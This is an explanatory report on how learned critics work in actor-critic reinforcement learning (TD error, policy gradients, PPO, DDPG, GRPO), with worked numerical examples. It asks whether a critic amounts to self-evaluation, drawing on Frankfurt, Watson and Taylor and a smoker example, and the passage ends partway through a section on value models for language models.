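# Learned critics in actor-critic reinforcement learning as a form of self-evaluation

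## What does a learned critic do?

Actor-critic methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. An actor-critic system learns both a rule for choosing actions (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). During training, the critic's estimates help determine which actions the actor becomes more or less likely to choose. Researchers have used the design since the early 1980s, and versions of it have trained simulated robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

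The critic scores the behaviour of the system it is part of, so it may be a form of self-evaluation. Whether it is depends on what the critic estimates and how those estimates affect the actor. Both are easier to state precisely in formulas than in words like "judge" and "approve".

A reward only measures how well things went, not what the learner should have done instead, so the learner has to vary its behaviour and compare the results. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) explains that in supervised learning, the error signal comes from a known correct answer and shows the learner which way to change.

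### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in a state s, which stands for everything about the situation that the agent can take into account. It takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. The reward is fixed by something outside the learner, such as the scoring rules of a game or a program that marks an answer right or wrong, and learning does not change it.

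The actor is a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is therefore literally a description of the agent's tendencies. In current systems, a neural network usually computes these probabilities, and learning consists of changing the network's parameters, θ.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a point onward, with later rewards discounted:

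G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the present action, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes immediately, as 0.9 if it comes one step later, and as about 0.35 ten steps later. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Barto, using Paul Werbos's terms, calls the pursuit of immediate reward a tactical objective and the pursuit of long-term return a strategic one. Most moments bring no reward, and a purely tactical learner cannot learn to set up rewards that come later.

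Two functions give the expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s if the agent follows its current policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage is the action value minus the state value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, sum to zero.

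Value functions depend on the policy as well as on the rewards. The same chess position has a different value for a strong player than for a beginner, because its value is the return that player can expect from there. A critic is a learned approximation of V or Q that the training algorithm uses to adjust the actor. In current systems the critic, like the actor, is usually a neural network.

### The temporal-difference error

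The simplest way to learn V(s) is to visit s, wait for the episode to end, add up the rewards that followed and move the estimate toward the total. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, works but is slow, and the total mixes the consequences of one action with those of every later action. Working out which actions led to which rewards is the temporal credit assignment problem, and a critic is one way to address it.

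The method rests on a consistency condition. Write out the return from s and separate off the first reward:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …) ] = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where E stands for the expected value. Correct values at neighbouring moments therefore have to fit together. Barto adds the converse, which is less obvious: predictions that satisfy the condition at every step must be correct. The amount by which two neighbouring estimates fail to fit is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

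δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Learning moves V(s) by a fraction of δ, toward the target r + γV(s′). This target uses another of the critic's own estimates, V(s′), in place of rewards that the learner has not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. Barto's answer to the apparent circularity is that the target includes one piece of real data, the reward r, that the old estimate lacked, so the process resembles "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". He writes that the estimates converge to the correct ones under fairly general conditions, though most of his discussion assumes a fixed policy. In an actor-critic system the policy keeps changing, so the values that the critic is estimating change too.

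Barto's diagram divides the critic into two parts. A fixed critic assigns the reward, which in an animal would be the reinforcing effect that evolution has wired in. An adaptive critic learns to predict the discounted sum of the rewards the fixed critic will assign. Both parts are inside the animal, and Barto warns against treating the actor as the whole animal or the critic as an outside agent. Later writers usually use "critic" to mean only the adaptive part.

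### One step of actor-critic learning

In the simplest version of the method, every step of experience goes through the same sequence.

1. The actor draws an action a from the probabilities π(a|s).
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The algorithm computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), with V(s′) set to zero if the episode has ended.
4. It updates the critic: V(s) ← V(s) + βδ.
5. It updates the actor: θ ← θ + αδ∇ln π(a|s).

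The step sizes α and β are small positive numbers. The expression ∇ln π(a|s) is a direction in the space of the policy's parameters, the one in which action a becomes more likely in state s most quickly. A positive δ moves the parameters that way and a negative δ moves them the opposite way. (If the critic is a neural network, step 4 changes the network's parameters so that its output for s shifts in the direction of δ. The idea is the same.)

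Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, V(s) is 1.0 and V(s′) is 2.0. Then

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 0.8

With β = 0.1, the critic's estimate for s rises from 1.0 to 1.08. The actor in this example chooses between two actions, each with an initial probability of 0.5. It stores a numerical preference for each action and converts the preferences to probabilities with the softmax rule, which raises e to the power of each preference and divides each result by the sum of the results. With α = 0.5, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.2, the other falls by 0.2, and the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.50 to about 0.60.

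The update reinforced the action even though no reward arrived, because the agent moved from a state with a lower estimate to one with a higher estimate. Had the critic's estimate for s′ been 1.0, δ would have been −0.1, and the update would have made the action less likely, even with the same reward and next state. The actor responds only to the immediate signal δ, but δ includes the critic's forecast of future reward. In Barto's terms, this lets a tactical learner serve a strategic objective.

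An untrained critic has no useful forecasts. It learns to predict reward first at the steps closest to the reward, then at earlier ones. Barto shows this with tasks in which reward comes only at the end of a correct sequence, such as a monkey reaching for food and bringing it to its mouth. Suppose a task has three actions in a row and only the last earns a reward, which is 1. There is no discounting, all estimates start at 0, and β = 0.5. The TD errors on the first four successful trials are as follows.

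| Trial | After first action | After second action | After third action (reward 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The first trial strengthens only the last action. The critic's estimate for the state just before that action is then 0.5, so on the second trial arriving in that state produces a positive error, which strengthens the second action too. By the third trial, the first action is also strengthened. Meanwhile, the error at the reward shrinks as the reward becomes predictable. Once every estimate is correct, every error is zero and learning stops. Barto was interested in this pattern because dopamine neurons in monkeys show similar activity during similar tasks, which suggested to him that these neurons carry a signal like δ.

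### A choice between safe and risky

A case with a single decision makes values and advantages easy to check by hand. The agent is in one state and chooses once, after which the episode ends. The action "safe" pays 1. The action "risky" pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, so on average it pays 2. The present policy picks risky a quarter of the time. Then

V = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25

A(safe) = 1 − 1.25 = −0.25

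A(risky) = 2 − 1.25 = +0.75

Training that follows these advantages makes risky more common, which is correct if the aim is to maximise expected reward. (A person might have reasons to prefer the certain 1, but nothing in the return as defined here represents such reasons.)

The learner observes single outcomes, not advantages. The episode ends after one action, so when V is correct, the TD error is the payment minus 1.25. A risky choice that pays 4 gives a TD error of +2.75. One that pays 0 gives −1.25, so half of all risky choices make the learner less likely to choose risky again. Only the average of the two errors, 0.75, equals the advantage. In general, if the critic's V is exact, the expected TD error after an action equals that action's advantage, which is why the algorithm can use δ in place of the advantage.

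V and the advantage also change as the policy changes, even though the payments stay the same. Once the agent picks risky half the time, V is 1.5 and the advantage of risky has fallen to 0.5. Once it always picks risky, V is 2 and the advantage is 0. The advantage falls because it measures how far an action's expected payment is above or below the agent's current average.

### From pole-balancing to the policy gradient theorem

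The best-known early system of this kind balanced a pole hinged to a movable cart by applying forces to the cart's base. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes the system's two neuron-like units. The associative search element held the control rule, and the adaptive critic element learned to evaluate the control decisions moment by moment. The task was hard because the only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track, perhaps long after the push that had caused the failure.

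The critic converted the rare failure signal into a frequent one. If failure counts as −1 and everything else as 0, a critic might estimate −0.6 when the pole is tilting badly and −0.2 when it is nearly upright. With γ = 0.9, a push that moves the pole from the first state to the second gives a TD error of −0.18 + 0.6 = +0.42, so the actor receives positive reinforcement even though the task has no positive rewards.

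Barto motivates the actor's rule by a commonsense idea: strengthen a tendency if its consequences were better than predicted and weaken it if they were worse. The policy gradient theorem gave rules of this sort a firmer footing. Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis obtained it in the late 1990s, and Richard Sutton and three colleagues did so independently at about the same time. Let J(θ) be the expected return from the start of an episode under the policy with parameters θ. A change in θ alters what the agent does in each state, and that effect is easy to compute. It also alters which states the agent ends up in, and that depends on an environment whose workings the learner does not know. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give the theorem as

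∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s under the present policy, and ∝ means "proportional to". The derivative of μ, the part nobody knows how to compute, does not appear.

The proof starts from V(s), which is the sum of π(a|s)Q(s,a) over actions. By the product rule, its gradient has one part from the change in π and another from the change in Q. Q(s,a) is the expected next reward plus the expected value of V(s′). Once the action is given, the expected reward does not depend on θ, but V(s′) does. The gradient of V(s) therefore contains the gradient of V(s′), which expands in the same way. Repeating the expansion leaves the term Q∇π, collected once for every visit to every state, and counting the visits gives μ.

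An agent that follows its policy visits states in the proportions μ anyway, so it can estimate the sum from experience. Two substitutions turn the theorem into an algorithm. The sum over all actions gives way to the one action that the agent took, which requires dividing by that action's probability (and ∇π/π is the same thing as ∇ln π). The observed return G takes the place of Q. The result is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

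θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s)

The division keeps the contest fair. Without it, an action that the policy already favours would gain simply because it comes up more often.

REINFORCE needs no critic. Its updates point in the right direction on average but are very noisy, and a value function first enters as a remedy for the noise. A baseline is a quantity b(s) that the algorithm subtracts from the return, so that G − b(s) takes the place of G. As long as b(s) does not depend on the action, the expected update is unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are:

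Σₐ b(s)∇π(a|s) = b(s)∇1 = 0

An estimate of V(s) is a natural choice of baseline. As Sutton and Barto point out, some states have high values for every action and others have low values for every action, so the baseline should rise and fall with the value of the state.

The safe/risky case shows how much a baseline can matter. Without one, every choice of safe earns +1 and pushes the policy toward safe. The policy chooses safe three times out of four, and it improves on average only because the occasional payment of 4 pushes much harder toward risky. With a baseline of 1.25, a choice of safe counts as −0.25 and pushes the policy slightly toward risky. Under the softmax rule, the average push on the preference for risky is 0.1875 times the step size in both cases, but the baseline reduces the variance of that push from about 1.14 to about 0.61 times the step size squared.

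One-step actor-critic learning also replaces the return G with r + γV(s′), so that G − V(s) becomes δ. The learner no longer has to wait for the end of the episode, and the noise drops further. However, an inaccurate V(s′) can change the average direction of the update, whereas an inaccurate baseline affects only the noise. For this reason, some authors reserve the word "critic" for a value function that bootstraps.

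### Scoring the actor's choices, or giving it a slope to climb

Modern algorithms connect the critic to the actor in two different ways. In the first, used by A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the critic estimates V, and its output reaches the actor only as part of a score for an action the actor has already taken. The score also includes the environment's response to that action.

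PPO usually scores actions by generalised advantage estimation, which *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a weighted mixture of estimates over different numbers of steps. The k-step estimate is the sum of k discounted rewards and the critic's discounted estimate for the state that follows, minus V(s). When k = 1, this is the TD error. When k covers all the remaining steps, it is the full return minus the baseline, with no bootstrapping. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weights. A low λ relies more on the critic's estimates for later states, while λ = 1 uses the critic only as a baseline. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between V(s) and a target that the algorithm computes from the same experience.

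PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let ρ be the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability when the agent took it, and let Â be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min{ ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â }

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a risky choice that paid 4 adds nothing more to the objective once the probability of risky has gone from 0.25 to 0.30. The bound restrains the response to a lucky draw, though the next batch can move the policy again.

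DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic) work on another principle. They suit continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, and their critic estimates Q(s,a). A neural network for Q is a smooth function of the action, so the algorithm can compute which small change in the action would raise the estimate, and it adjusts the actor to make that change. In DDPG the actor outputs a single action a = f(s), and its parameters move along

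∇ₐQ(s,a) ∇f(s)

that is, the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, multiplied by the effect of the actor's parameters on the action.

Suppose the critic's estimate for action a in some state is Q = 2 − (a − 0.7)² and the actor currently outputs 0.3. The slope there is 0.8, so the update raises the output, and repeated updates move it toward 0.7 even if the agent has never tried 0.7. That action may not earn the most reward in the environment, and the agent finds out only when new experience corrects the critic. TD3 guards against overestimation by adding a second critic and building its learning target from the lower of the two estimates. SAC usually does the same, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random.

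PPO makes an action more likely if the agent took it and the estimated result was better than average, whereas DDPG can shift its policy toward an action based only on the critic's estimate, even if the agent never took it.

### Language models and the group average

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward often comes only once, at the end. For example, it may be 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Early training from human feedback mostly used PPO, with a separate network as the critic.

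GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without the critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. A variant with the name Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ. The rest of the objective can stay as in PPO.

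A group of four tries at the safe/risky choice might earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 4, where the 4 comes from the risky option. The average is 1.75, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each safe try has an advantage of −0.75 and the risky try has +2.25. If the risky try had earned 0, the average would have been 0.75, giving each safe try +0.25 and the risky one −0.75. Over many groups the average reward is 1.25, which is V under this policy. GRPO therefore also compares an outcome with what the policy achieves on average, but it computes a new average for each group, whereas a critic learns the average and keeps it for the next update.

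Without a critic, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it cannot single out the line on which a proof went wrong, and a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal. However, it doesn't need to store a second network, and its advantages contain no critic error. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, although papers on several newer critic-based methods have reported strong results and the better choice varies with batch size and task.

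### After training

All these methods train a policy that can select actions without a value function, though one may help in learning the policy's parameters. Sutton and Barto make this the defining feature of the approach. After training, developers typically deploy only the actor. A language model trained with PPO, for example, writes its answers without running the critic, and any effect the critic had is already part of the policy's parameters. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, is one exception. It ran a learned value network during play to assess the positions that its search reached, so the value estimates directly influenced its next move.

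## What would count as an agent evaluating its own tendencies?

Whether a critic trained on a fixed reward lets a system evaluate itself depends on what self-evaluation requires. Much of the careful thought on this question concerns people. In the 1970s the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Charles Taylor each tried to say what a person does when she judges her own desires. They wanted to explain human agency and responsibility, and they disagreed on points that affect what should count as self-evaluation.

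One example can illustrate all of them. Ruth has smoked for twenty years. She craves a cigarette after dinner, and she has been thinking about quitting.

### Wanting a desire to lose

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, or to refrain from it, a first-order desire. Ruth's craving is one, and many animals have them. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Ruth has one if she wishes she didn't want to smoke. Frankfurt thinks only humans form second-order desires, and he calls the capacity behind them "reflective self-evaluation". Watson reprinted the paper in *Free Will* (1982), together with Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976).

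Some second-order desires are wishes to have a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug to understand them better, but does not want the craving ever to make him take the drug. Frankfurt cares more about what he calls a second-order volition, the wish that a particular desire lead to action. Ruth has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to stay off cigarettes, rather than her craving, to determine whether she smokes after dinner.

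Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who all find their craving irresistible. If they were smokers, the first would hate the habit, fight it every evening and lose. The second would be delighted with it and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom he calls a wanton, might also feel torn between smoking and refraining, but would not care which desire won. All three would smoke, so an observer could not tell from one evening's behaviour which of them had evaluated the habit.

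A wanton can reason about how to satisfy a desire, for example by working out which shop still sells cigarettes at midnight and how to pay for them, but she never asks whether she wants to act on that desire. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, makes a similar point about an insect that someone is trying to swat. The insect keeps adjusting its flight to the hand's movements, which Frankfurt is willing to call intelligent, but he denies that it deliberates. On his view, therefore, skilful adjustment to circumstances is not enough for self-evaluation.

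Frankfurt's 1971 essay requires little beyond the second-order volition itself. A person need not form it deliberately or have a good basis for it, and the desires involved may even be unconscious. In a footnote, Frankfurt writes that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously. If Ruth wants to quit because of a horoscope, her volition has the same standing as one she forms after seeing a scan of her lungs.

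### The regress objection

If a second-order volition is only a preference, it is unclear why it should have authority over the desire it concerns. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Suppose Ruth wants her craving not to determine what she does, but she also likes seeing herself as a smoker, so part of her wants the craving to determine it. Her two second-order desires conflict. A third-order desire might favour one of them, but the same question then arises about the third-order desire, and so on without end. Watson writes that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them only increases the number of competing desires.

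Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he answered that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson found this either arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to consider higher orders, or an admission that commitment matters rather than the hierarchy. If commitment is what matters, Ruth could commit herself directly to not smoking, without any desire about her desires.

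Frankfurt later replied in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). According to Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been obscure, but denied that stopping the regress has to be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a calculation. Someone who has added up a column of figures can keep rechecking the total, but once the results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it is sensible to stop. Similarly, Ruth can stop asking whether she really wants to quit when she finds no conflict in her wish and expects to find none. In 1992 Frankfurt added the notion of satisfaction, a state in which the whole mind has no tendency to change its condition.

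The comparison with arithmetic answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it does less to explain authority. A column of figures has a correct sum regardless of how often anyone checks it, and agreement between checks is evidence of that sum. Ruth's repeated agreement with herself might show only that she keeps agreeing. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are conditioned to like their place in society, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. They could also pass Frankfurt's later test, since good conditioning would leave no conflict to find. Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a criterion and fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active.

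Peeters also reports the philosopher David Velleman's worry about disowning desires. Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Velleman's reading, trying to shut out the hatred made him ill. Ruth could likewise say that the craving is "not really me" and be wrong about herself. Frankfurt replied that identifying with one desire does not require repressing the other. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of repression, but a person can still reject a desire without judging it accurately.

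One part of an agent has authority over another only if its judgments about that part can be right or wrong. Merely having an attitude toward it is not enough.

### What Ruth values and what moves her

Watson proposes distinguishing desires by their source. Ruth may want a cigarette because she craves it, or because she enjoys the ten minutes on the balcony with her brother. She wants the same thing either way, but only the second desire comes from what she values. On Watson's account, an agent's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life.

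He develops this into a distinction between two systems. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with the agent's factual beliefs, produces her judgements about the best thing to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, because valuing something normally involves being inclined to pursue it, but they can differ. Ruth might see no value in a cigarette and crave one anyway. Or she might grant that smoking is pleasant but find her craving far stronger than so small a pleasure deserves. If she judges that she should not smoke tonight and then lights up, her motivational system has led her to act against the judgement her valuational system produced.

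Feeling criticised from within is not a reliable sign of valuing. Watson describes someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, though he now sees no justification for staying married. Similarly, if Ruth's parents were strict, she may feel guilty about every cigarette while thinking that one a week does no harm. Her guilt is worded as an evaluation ("smoking is a filthy habit"), but it contradicts her own judgement.

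Watson thinks evaluation usually begins with actions. Ruth first asks whether to smoke tonight, and her reasons for not smoking are then also reasons for wanting the craving not to move her. This seems truer to ordinary life than Frankfurt's picture of a person surveying her desires and choosing which should move her to act. But Ruth can judge tonight's cigarette without judging the habit. If she refuses one because she has a cold, she may have no objection to her smoking in general.

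### Weighing costs and judging worth

Taylor distinguishes two ways a person can evaluate a desire. A "simple weigher" asks which option brings more of what she wants. If Ruth is a simple weigher, she sets the pleasure of smoking against the price of cigarettes, getting out of breath on the stairs and the risk of cancer. A "strong evaluator" also asks what kind of person would have the desire, and answers in terms such as "dignified" and "degrading". Ruth is a strong evaluator if she finds it humiliating that her need for a cigarette determines when she leaves the table.

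If somebody invented a free and harmless cigarette, the weigher would no longer have a case against smoking, because the things she wanted conflicted only through circumstance. The strong evaluator would still object if the new cigarette were just as addictive, because her objection was to the dependence. Taylor's own example is a man who is addicted to over-eating and longs to be free of it, until someone persuades him to think of it as a matter of cholesterol and general health. His goal is still to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor argues that his desire to control himself has become a different desire, because he no longer understands it as a search for self-respect.

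If describing a motive can change it, the description can't be checked against a fixed object. Taylor still insists that some descriptions are more truthful than others, and that people can deceive themselves about what matters to them. Any evaluation, along with the standard behind it, is therefore always open to re-evaluation. Someone who adopts the utilitarian principle and settles every question by calculating satisfaction has a definite standard, but has declined to ask whether it is the right one. To ask that, a person has to return to what Taylor calls her "deepest unstructured sense of what is important" and try to put it into better words.

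Taylor does not think that people simply choose their standards. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance, and held that only a choice without grounds could settle it. Taylor answers that if the man's choice created both obligations, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He can't, which is why the dilemma is painful. Ruth, too, cannot make her dependence dignified by deciding that it is, though she might come to see that she had been ashamed of the wrong thing.

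Taylor doubts that anyone could be a full person while only weighing pros and cons. That is hard to establish, and he admits that a utilitarian could explain talk of degradation as a leftover childhood fear of punishment. His point about yardsticks does not depend on the claim about persons. Someone who weighs pros and cons can also ask whether she has been counting the right things.

### Five tests

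The following set of tests is original to this report. It draws on all three philosophers, though each would probably want to amend it. "Disposition" here means the same as "tendency".

1. The judgement is about the agent's own dispositions.
2. The judge is part of the agent.
3. The verdict changes the dispositions.
4. The judge can be right where the disposition is wrong, and stays right under pressure from it.
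5. The agent can revise the standard it judges by.

Test 1 keeps Frankfurt's idea that self-evaluation is directed inward. Ruth's refusal of one cigarette because of a cold therefore does not count, since she has to judge the habit. Her judgements of single evenings would be enough, though, if they added up to a view of how she tends to behave.

Test 2 concerns where the judgement takes place, whatever its origin. Ruth's judgement that smoking is bad for her can be her own even if she learned it from her mother. Frankfurt similarly argues in his later lectures that a person makes an attitude her own by identifying with it, whether or not she caused herself to have it. But as the *Brave New World* case shows, a judgement can take place inside the agent and still come entirely from someone else's design, so passing test 2 is little evidence of independence.

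Test 3 requires the evaluation to change the tendency itself, which makes it stricter than Frankfurt's account. His unwilling addict condemns his craving and struggles against it, but he fails the test if the craving never weakens, even though it would be odd to deny that he judges himself. The reason for the test is that a verdict that changes nothing is only a commentary on the agent's behaviour. Watson partly supports this when he says that an alleged evaluation which never inclined a person to act would not really be her evaluation. The change can also strengthen the tendency, as with the addict who would revive a fading craving. Preventing an act is not enough to pass. If Ruth gives her cigarettes to a neighbour for the evening, she may stop herself from smoking that night, but her tendency to smoke may be as strong as ever in the morning.

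"Right" in test 4 means right by the judge's own standard. If Ruth's standard is her health, her judgement is right when it condemns a habit that is damaging her lungs, even if health is the wrong thing to care about most. The harder half of the test is staying right under pressure. Watson describes desires that "color" a person's evaluations for as long as they last. On her third day without a cigarette, Ruth may think that she has been under a lot of strain and that one would do her good, though she did not believe this the day before and will not believe it next week. The craving has temporarily distorted her judgement when she most needs it to be right.

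A judgement can vary with a desire without being corrupted by it. Even on days when she has no craving, Ruth might think that a cigarette is worth having when she craves one and pointless when she doesn't. Watson would accept that as a stable judgement about when smoking is worthwhile. It would count against her if only the craving could produce the judgement, and she rejected it both before the craving came and after it passed.

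Test 5 comes from Taylor, and an agent can pass it without stepping outside all its standards at once. Watson argues that doing so is impossible, because a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of others she keeps. Ruth might begin by judging her smoking only by how long she is likely to live, and then notice that she cares more about being free of the habit than about the extra years. Her other concerns would then give her a reason to change the standard. If a hypnotist replaced the standard overnight instead, it would change without Ruth revising it.

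None of the five tests involves consciousness. Frankfurt's later account does, since it starts from the human ability to stand back from and observe one's own stream of consciousness. The tests concern only how the judging part relates to the dispositions, so something could pass them without having any experience, and passing them would not make it a person.

### A thermostat and a doctor

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. A doctor examines a patient and tells her to stop smoking. Both help to correct something, but they fall short of self-evaluation for different reasons.

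| Test | Thermostat | Ruth's doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. About the agent's own dispositions | Fails: the reading concerns the room | Passes: he assesses her smoking |
| 2. Judge is part of the agent | Passes: sensor and switch belong to one device | Fails: he is another person |
| 3. Verdict changes the dispositions | Fails: the boiler goes on or off, but the switching rule stays the same | Passes only if his advice alters her habit |
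| 4. Can be right against the disposition, and stays right | Fails: the device has nothing apart from its switching rule that could show the rule to be wrong | Passes: he does not share her craving |
| 5. Agent can revise the standard | Fails: the householder sets the dial | Fails: if he changes his standard, Ruth has not revised hers |

The doctor is in some ways a better judge than Ruth, because her craving does not affect him, but his judgement is still evaluation by someone else. If Ruth adopts his view and keeps applying it when he is not there, the judgement becomes hers, and her craving can then influence it.

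A more elaborate thermostat may pass more of the tests than the ordinary one. Suppose it records how far the room overshoots the setting each time the boiler runs, and uses the record to switch the boiler off earlier next time. It changes its own switching rule, using the overshoot as information about how well that rule works. With a well-placed sensor, it arguably passes tests 1 to 4. But if the installer puts the sensor just above a radiator, the boiler's heat warms the sensor before it warms the room. The recorded temperature is then too high because the boiler is on, and the device may adjust its rule in the wrong direction. This resembles Ruth's third day, and the device would fail test 4.

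### A weak sense and a strong sense

An agent evaluates itself in the weak sense if it passes tests 1 to 4, and in the strong sense if it passes all five. Taylor uses these labels differently. His strong evaluator has a vocabulary of worth, while the strong sense here requires only that the agent can revise its standard, whatever terms it uses.

An agent needs to pass only the tests before test 5 to count as evaluating its own tendencies, because it can correct itself by a standard it cannot question. Suppose Ruth cares only about living as long as possible, and nothing could lead her to reconsider this. She can still notice that smoking works against this goal, hold to that judgement while a craving lasts, and gradually come to smoke less. She would then have evaluated her habit, even though she had no way of finding out that a long life was the wrong standard for judging it.

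A self-adjusting thermostat may satisfy the weak sense, which some readers will see as a reason to reject it. But the weak sense does exclude the wanton, who has no view of the habit, and the smoker whose judgement gives way every time the craving returns. People do not always meet the strong sense either. Taylor says that questioning one's basic standards takes discipline and time, and that it is much easier to live with whatever formulations one's society already provides.

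## What does the critic judge, and by whose standard?

Real critics make mistakes, and the next section examines how those mistakes affect learning. This section assumes that the critic makes none, so V(s) and Q(s,a) always equal the returns the agent can expect under its current policy. Even then, the critic might fail three of the five tests. Its estimates might not be about the agent's tendencies (test 1), it might not be part of the agent (test 2), and the agent might be unable to revise the standard behind the estimates (test 5).

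### How the agent's habits enter the estimate

In the safe/risky case, "safe" pays 1 and "risky" pays 2 on average. When the policy picks risky a quarter of the time, V is 1.25 and the advantages are −0.25 for safe and +0.75 for risky. Now let the policy pick risky three quarters of the time:

V = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75

A(safe) = 1 − 1.75 = −0.75

A(risky) = 2 − 1.75 = +0.25

The advantages have changed with the agent's tendencies, but their order has not. For a single decision, Q(safe) and Q(risky) are just the average payments, so the critic's ranking of the two options does not depend on the policy, which only determines where zero lies on the scale.

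It stops being correct when one decision leads to another. For example, the agent might first have to choose between leaving with 1.5 and entering the safe/risky choice, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it then picks risky a quarter of the time, entering is worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, which is less than 1.5. If it picks risky three quarters of the time, entering is worth 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575, which is more. The environment is the same in both cases, so entering is a mistake in the first only because the agent picks safe too often. Similarly, whether Ruth should spend the evening with friends who smoke depends partly on what she tends to do when offered a cigarette.

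An exact V therefore contains information about the agent's tendencies, but a forecast of return is not yet a judgement of them. The advantage is closer to a judgement, because it compares an action with what the policy does on average. The policy gradient theorem shows how to combine these comparisons, over all the states the agent visits, into a direction for changing the policy. Under Test 1, judgements of single occasions count if they add up to a view of the habit, as they do here. A positive advantage for risky means that the policy would do better if it picked risky more often.

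### A critic without access to the policy

An ordinary critic takes a state, or a state and an action, as input, but not the policy's parameters θ. If an engineer replaced the actor with a completely different one, the critic would give the same outputs for the same inputs until it was trained further. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Policy Evaluation Networks* that value functions learn from transitions that many past policies produced, without labels showing which policy produced each one. Policies the agent has abandoned can therefore still influence the estimates, perhaps unpredictably.

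In the safe/risky choice, suppose the policy jumps from picking risky a quarter of the time to three quarters, and the critic's step size β is 0.1. Right after the jump, the critic's estimate is still 1.25, but the true value is 1.75. Each episode closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so the critic needs about 22 episodes to close nine tenths of it.

This is not a serious objection, because a judgement can be about something the judge can't inspect directly. Ruth can't inspect her dispositions either. She knows that she smokes when she is nervous mostly because she has noticed herself doing it. An estimate can be about a tendency if changes in the tendency lead to changes in the estimate. An ordinary critic meets this condition with a delay, and the ideal critic is assumed to meet it without one. The ideal critic therefore passes test 1, although it is connected to the policy only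 through the experience the policy generates.

An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much that experience matters. Whether a partial solution will end up correct depends on who finishes it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 read partial solutions to mathematics problems and estimate the chance that a particular 8-billion-parameter model would complete them correctly. The mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave the smaller model's size and average success rate, and asked GPT-5 to infer the model's abilities from the partial solution.

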